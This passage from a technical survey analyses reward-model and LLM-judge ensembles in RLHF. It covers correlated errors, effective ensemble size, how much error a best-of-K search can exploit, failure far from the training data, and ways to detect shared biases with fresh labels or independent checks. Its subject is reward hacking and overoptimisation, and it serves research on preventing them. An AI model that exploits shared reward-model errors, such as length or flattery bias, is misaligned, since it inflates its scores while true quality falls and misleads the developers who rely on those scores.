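where $q$ is the response's true quality, $c$ is the error that all the judges share and $u_j$ is the judge's individual error. The average of $J$ scores is $q + c + \bar u$, where $\bar u$ is the average individual error. Each judge's distance from that average is $u_j - \bar u$, which does not contain $c$. If the errors are independent and every $u_j$ has the same variance, then

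$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the average}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u),$$

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for a response.

Disagreement can therefore be a misleading guide to which ensemble is safer. If ten judges share an error with a variance of 0.9 and their individual errors each have a variance of 0.1, their disagreement is 0.09, but the error of their average has a variance of 0.91. If the two variances are swapped, disagreement rises to 0.81, while the variance of the average's error falls to 0.19.

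No analysis of the scores can recover the shared error without further assumptions. To see why, choose any function $h$ of the prompt and response that averages zero over the candidate responses. Add $h$ to the true quality and subtract it from the shared error:

$$(q + h) + (c - h) + u_j = q + c + u_j.$$

Suppose all ten judges in an ensemble score long answers one point above short ones. Long answers may really be one point better, or they may be no better and every judge overrates them by a point. The scores would be the same in either case, and so would any statistic computed from them, including their correlations. Adding judges of the same kind would not help. To tell which explanation is right, someone has to compare the answers with evidence from outside the ensemble.

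### How many judges an ensemble is worth

If every judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average's error is $\sigma^2/J_{\text{eff}}$, where

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

The effective size of an ensemble is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 have an effective size of $10/5.5$, or about 1.8. As the number of judges grows, the effective size approaches $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, so averaging any number of judges with a correlation of 0.5 is no more accurate than averaging two independent ones.

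| Correlation between errors | 5 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for training. As an ensemble grows, the policy that is optimal for its average score approaches the one that is optimal for the members' expected score. That is the policy the developer wants if the members are right on average, but if they share a bias, a larger ensemble only brings the policy closer to the biased optimum. The remaining gap in true reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{J}$, where $J$ is the number of members. However, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.1, the worst-case constant in the bound is about five billion,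 so the theorem doesn't indicate how many members would be enough.

The errors of real models are highly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority answer of 100 human annotators was taken as correct. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Ambiguous items don't fully explain the correlation, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

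*SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked labels for online shopping. Afrin and Shihab measured four reward models from three families on responses from two small language models.

| Audit | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, RewardBench preferences | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
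| *SynthAVE*, shopping labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Afrin and Shihab, reward models | 4 | about 0.5 | 1.5–1.6 |

The last row may be too pessimistic because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against a held-out reward model, and any mistake by that model looks like an error shared by all four judges. The effective size also describes only average accuracy. A panel with an effective size of two can still be useful, and the one in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better, but a developer would need correct answers to identify that judge.

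### What a search can exploit

A small error in the average matters more when a policy searches for responses with high scores. Let $z_1,\dots,z_K$ be the ensemble's errors on $K$ candidate responses, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $v$. For any $t > 0$, the largest error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big] \le \frac{1}{t}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t z_k}\big] \le \frac{\log K}{t} + \frac{t v}{2}.$$

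Choosing $t = \sqrt{2\log K/v}$ makes the right side as small as possible and gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big] \le \sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

This limits how much the ensemble overrates the response it selects, apart from any offset shared by all responses to the prompt. The earlier limit on lost quality is twice as large because the ensemble can also underrate the best response.

Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1 and the search covers 100 candidates. The bound is 3.0 points for one judge, 2.3 for ten judges with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.0 for ten independent judges. A larger search can exploit more error, but the bound rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, $K$. With the ten correlated judges, the bound reaches 3.0 points at about 4,300 candidates, compared with 100 candidates for one judge.

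Afrin and Shihab checked these predictions in the audit of four real reward models, where they compared the ensemble with a single judge on the best of 32 responses. With the ensemble, the overrating of the selected response fell from 1.19 to 0.80 for one response generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss in quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. An ensemble can therefore reduce score inflation without choosing much better responses.

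A second audit used school mathematics problems, where the correct answer is known. A small language model made 32 attempts at each of 120 problems, and five reward models chose among them. At least one attempt was correct for about 37% of the problems. The five models' average score selected a correct attempt for 12 problems, the best single model for 9, and a rule that penalised disagreement for 13. None of the alternative rules differed reliably from the plain average. The full ensemble selected a correct attempt 2.8 percentage points more often than a single reward model did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Only 3% of the small model's attempts were correct, so the test provides little evidence about policies that usually answer correctly.

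### Why estimates fail far from the training data

An uncertainty estimate can grow more slowly than the error as the policy changes. Suppose, for example, that an answer's quality rises by 1 point per 100 words up to 200 words, then falls at the same rate. The preference data contain only answers of up to 200 words. Five reward models fit straight lines to these data, with slopes of 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1 points per 100 words.

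| Length of answer | True quality | Average score | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 2 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 600 words | −2 | 6 | 0.42 |

The models disagree three times as much at 600 words as at 200, so the uncertainty estimate does rise with length, but the error rises from 0 to 8 points. To make the 200-word answer score higher, a developer would have to subtract more than 14 standard deviations. Adding more comparisons of short answers would make matters worse, because the five slopes would converge to 1, which would eliminate the disagreement but leave the 8-point error.

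*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that preference training can miss the best policy even with unlimited data. If a reward model can't represent the true reward exactly, its best fit depends on the set of responses, and training keeps changing that set.

*Helping or Herding?* offers a similar explanation for the five flaws it describes. Ensembles tend to express uncertainty well on close calls near the training data but underestimate it far away, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The researchers suspect that dropout and networks with added random components have the same weakness, because neither directly measures how far a response is from the training data. A method that does, such as the Bayesian linear head, would flag the 600-word answer if its features recorded length.

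Ensembles can work well far from the data if their members' errors there are independent. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained reward models in a small gridworld with two rooms, using data that came mostly from one room. Single models often gave wrongly high rewards in the other room, and many new agents trained on them earned almost no true reward. Every new agent trained on the average of five models did at least as well as the agent that had collected the data. These reward models had no pretraining and treated each square as a separate input, so their scores in the other room depended mostly on chance. Language reward models start with much more in common, so their errors may be less independent.

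### *Pessimism's Paradox*

Strong conservatism before reinforcement learning might itself cause problems. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO on UltraFeedback, using three values of $\beta$, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. They then trained each version further by reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. The reward was the average score from three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and they measured true quality by the share of correct answers.

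The researchers divided the reward and the accuracy by their starting values, then subtracted the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward. They measured damage as the area under this gap, counting only the periods when it was positive.

| DPO $\beta$ | Damage | Average disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high $\beta$ makes the policy's responses less varied and concentrates them where the reward models disagree. Reinforcement learning then has fewer ways to improve true quality and quickly finds the errors in the reward.

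Their measurements give this mechanism little support. The three policies had almost the same entropy, a measure of how varied their output is, at 0.81 to 0.82. The proof in the appendix implies that entropy rises with $\beta$, the opposite of what the mechanism requires. The high-$\beta$ policy's responses were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data, not further away.

The damage figures are doubtful too. With three conditions, a perfect ordering would arise by chance one time in six. The same $\beta$ also set the strength of the KL penalty during reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of offline conservatism from that of the later penalty. At $\beta = 0.31$, the gap reached about −3 million, probably because the first accuracy measurement was zero and the formula divided later accuracy by a constant of about $10^{-7}$, meant to prevent division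 by zero. A rise from zero to 36% accuracy would then produce a gap of −3 million, even though it would be a large improvement. If so, the three damage figures are not comparable in scale.

The study therefore provides only weak evidence that conservative offline training makes later reward hacking worse. It also tested a strong pull towards the reference policy rather than a penalty on uncertainty. The researchers recorded how much the reward models disagreed, but they trained the policy to maximise the plain average of the models' scores. If the proposed mechanism were right, penalising disagreement during reinforcement learning might even help, since the policy would lose reward for moving into the region where the reward models disagree.

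### More varied judges

One response to shared error is to choose judges whose mistakes are less correlated. According to the formula, cutting the correlation among Kohli's nine judges from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise their effective size from 2.2 to 3.5.

Using different pretraining seeds helped in *Helping or Herding?*, but pretraining several large models is very expensive. Using models from different companies is cheaper, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, with 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective size to 1.9. Asking the judges to reason step by step also raised the correlation between their errors.

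Human annotators may be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten of them are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. But Kohli draws labels at random from each item's annotations and treats the majority view as correct, so the estimate can't detect a mistake that most people make.

A developer who already knows of a shared flaw can try to remove it from each reward model. *One Bias After Another* tried this for sycophancy by removing the internal direction that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing. For one 8-billion-parameter model, this cut the rate of switching to the user's wrong answer from 36.5% to 16.0% on one benchmark, but for another, it raised the rate on mathematics from 75.6% to 88.7%.

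### Fresh human labels

New labels on the policy's current responses can reveal an error even if every reward model shares it. Suppose the reward models predict that people prefer a list to ordinary prose 80% of the time, when people are evenly split. A hundred comparisons of a list with prose would give a result near 50%, with a standard error of 5 points, so the mistake would be obvious. Optimisation makes the error easier to find because it makes the responses that the reward models misjudge more common. If 8% of responses are lists, a developer needs about 680 random pairs to get a hundred such comparisons. Once half of the responses are lists, about 200 pairs are enough.

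*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of labelling, reward modelling and policy training. Overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds, but the improvement levelled off after about three, and some overoptimisation remained. A gold reward model supplied the labels, so human biases played no part. If people prefer confident or flattering answers, fresh labels will reinforce that preference in the reward model.

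### Why two checks reveal more than one

Some responses can be checked without asking for anyone's preference. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, showing the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of prompts largely prevented the collapse in accuracy. The policy never saw which prompts these were. The reward was the logarithm of the evaluator's probability that the answer was correct, which may explain why so few prompts were enough. Raising that probability from 90% to 99.9% with empty assurances increased the reward by only 0.10, while a wrong answer that the evaluator could check and gave a probability of 0.001% received a reward of −11.5. With these values, the losses on 1% of prompts slightly outweigh the gains on the other 99%.

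Open-ended writing has no answer key, so a developer has to use an imperfect check, such as a human rating. A single imperfect check can expose a particular bias, but it can't show how large the ensemble's errors are overall. For example, if length affects people's ratings only through quality, comparing those ratings with the ensemble's scores for long and short answers will show whether the ensemble overrates long answers.

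Suppose the ensemble and one check differ by amounts with a variance of 1. All of that variance could come from errors in the ensemble, or all of it from errors in the check. A second check distinguishes the two cases. If the ensemble is wrong and both checks are accurate, the ensemble will differ from both by the same amount on every response. If the ensemble is right and the checks are noisy, its differences from the two checks will be unrelated.

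In symbols, let the ensemble's average score be $q+\bar e$ and the two checks be $q+\eta_1$ and $q+\eta_2$, all on the same scale and with errors that average zero. If the three errors are independent,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e-\eta_1) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e)+\mathrm{Var}(\eta_1), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\bar e-\eta_1,\ \bar e-\eta_2)=\mathrm{Var}(\bar e).$$

Afrin and Shihab confirmed this in a simulation where the ensemble's error had a variance of 0.625 and each check's error had a variance of 1. The estimate of the ensemble's error variance was 1.626 with one check and 0.623 with two.

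The checks must not share the ensemble's mistakes. Suppose the ensemble's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.8 comes from overrating length. If one check overrates length in exactly the same way, that part cancels, and the estimated variance falls to 0.2. If the two checks share a mistake that the ensemble doesn't make, the estimate will be too high.

Two reward models may work poorly as a pair of checks. Afrin and Shihab compared a reward model based on Llama with one based on Mistral. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where a developer most needs a substitute for an answer key. The estimated loss in quality on the open-ended prompts was 4.0 with one model and 7.3 with the other.

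Proving that the ensemble's error is small also takes a lot of data. With 80 pairs of responses to mathematics problems, a typical estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. Afrin and Shihab calculate that shrinking the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. Their bound makes few assumptions about the errors, so a rough estimate would need far fewer. For factual writing, a developer could combine human ratings with a different kind of check, such as whether the cited sources exist and support the claims. Both the ratings and the check would have to use the policy's latest responses.
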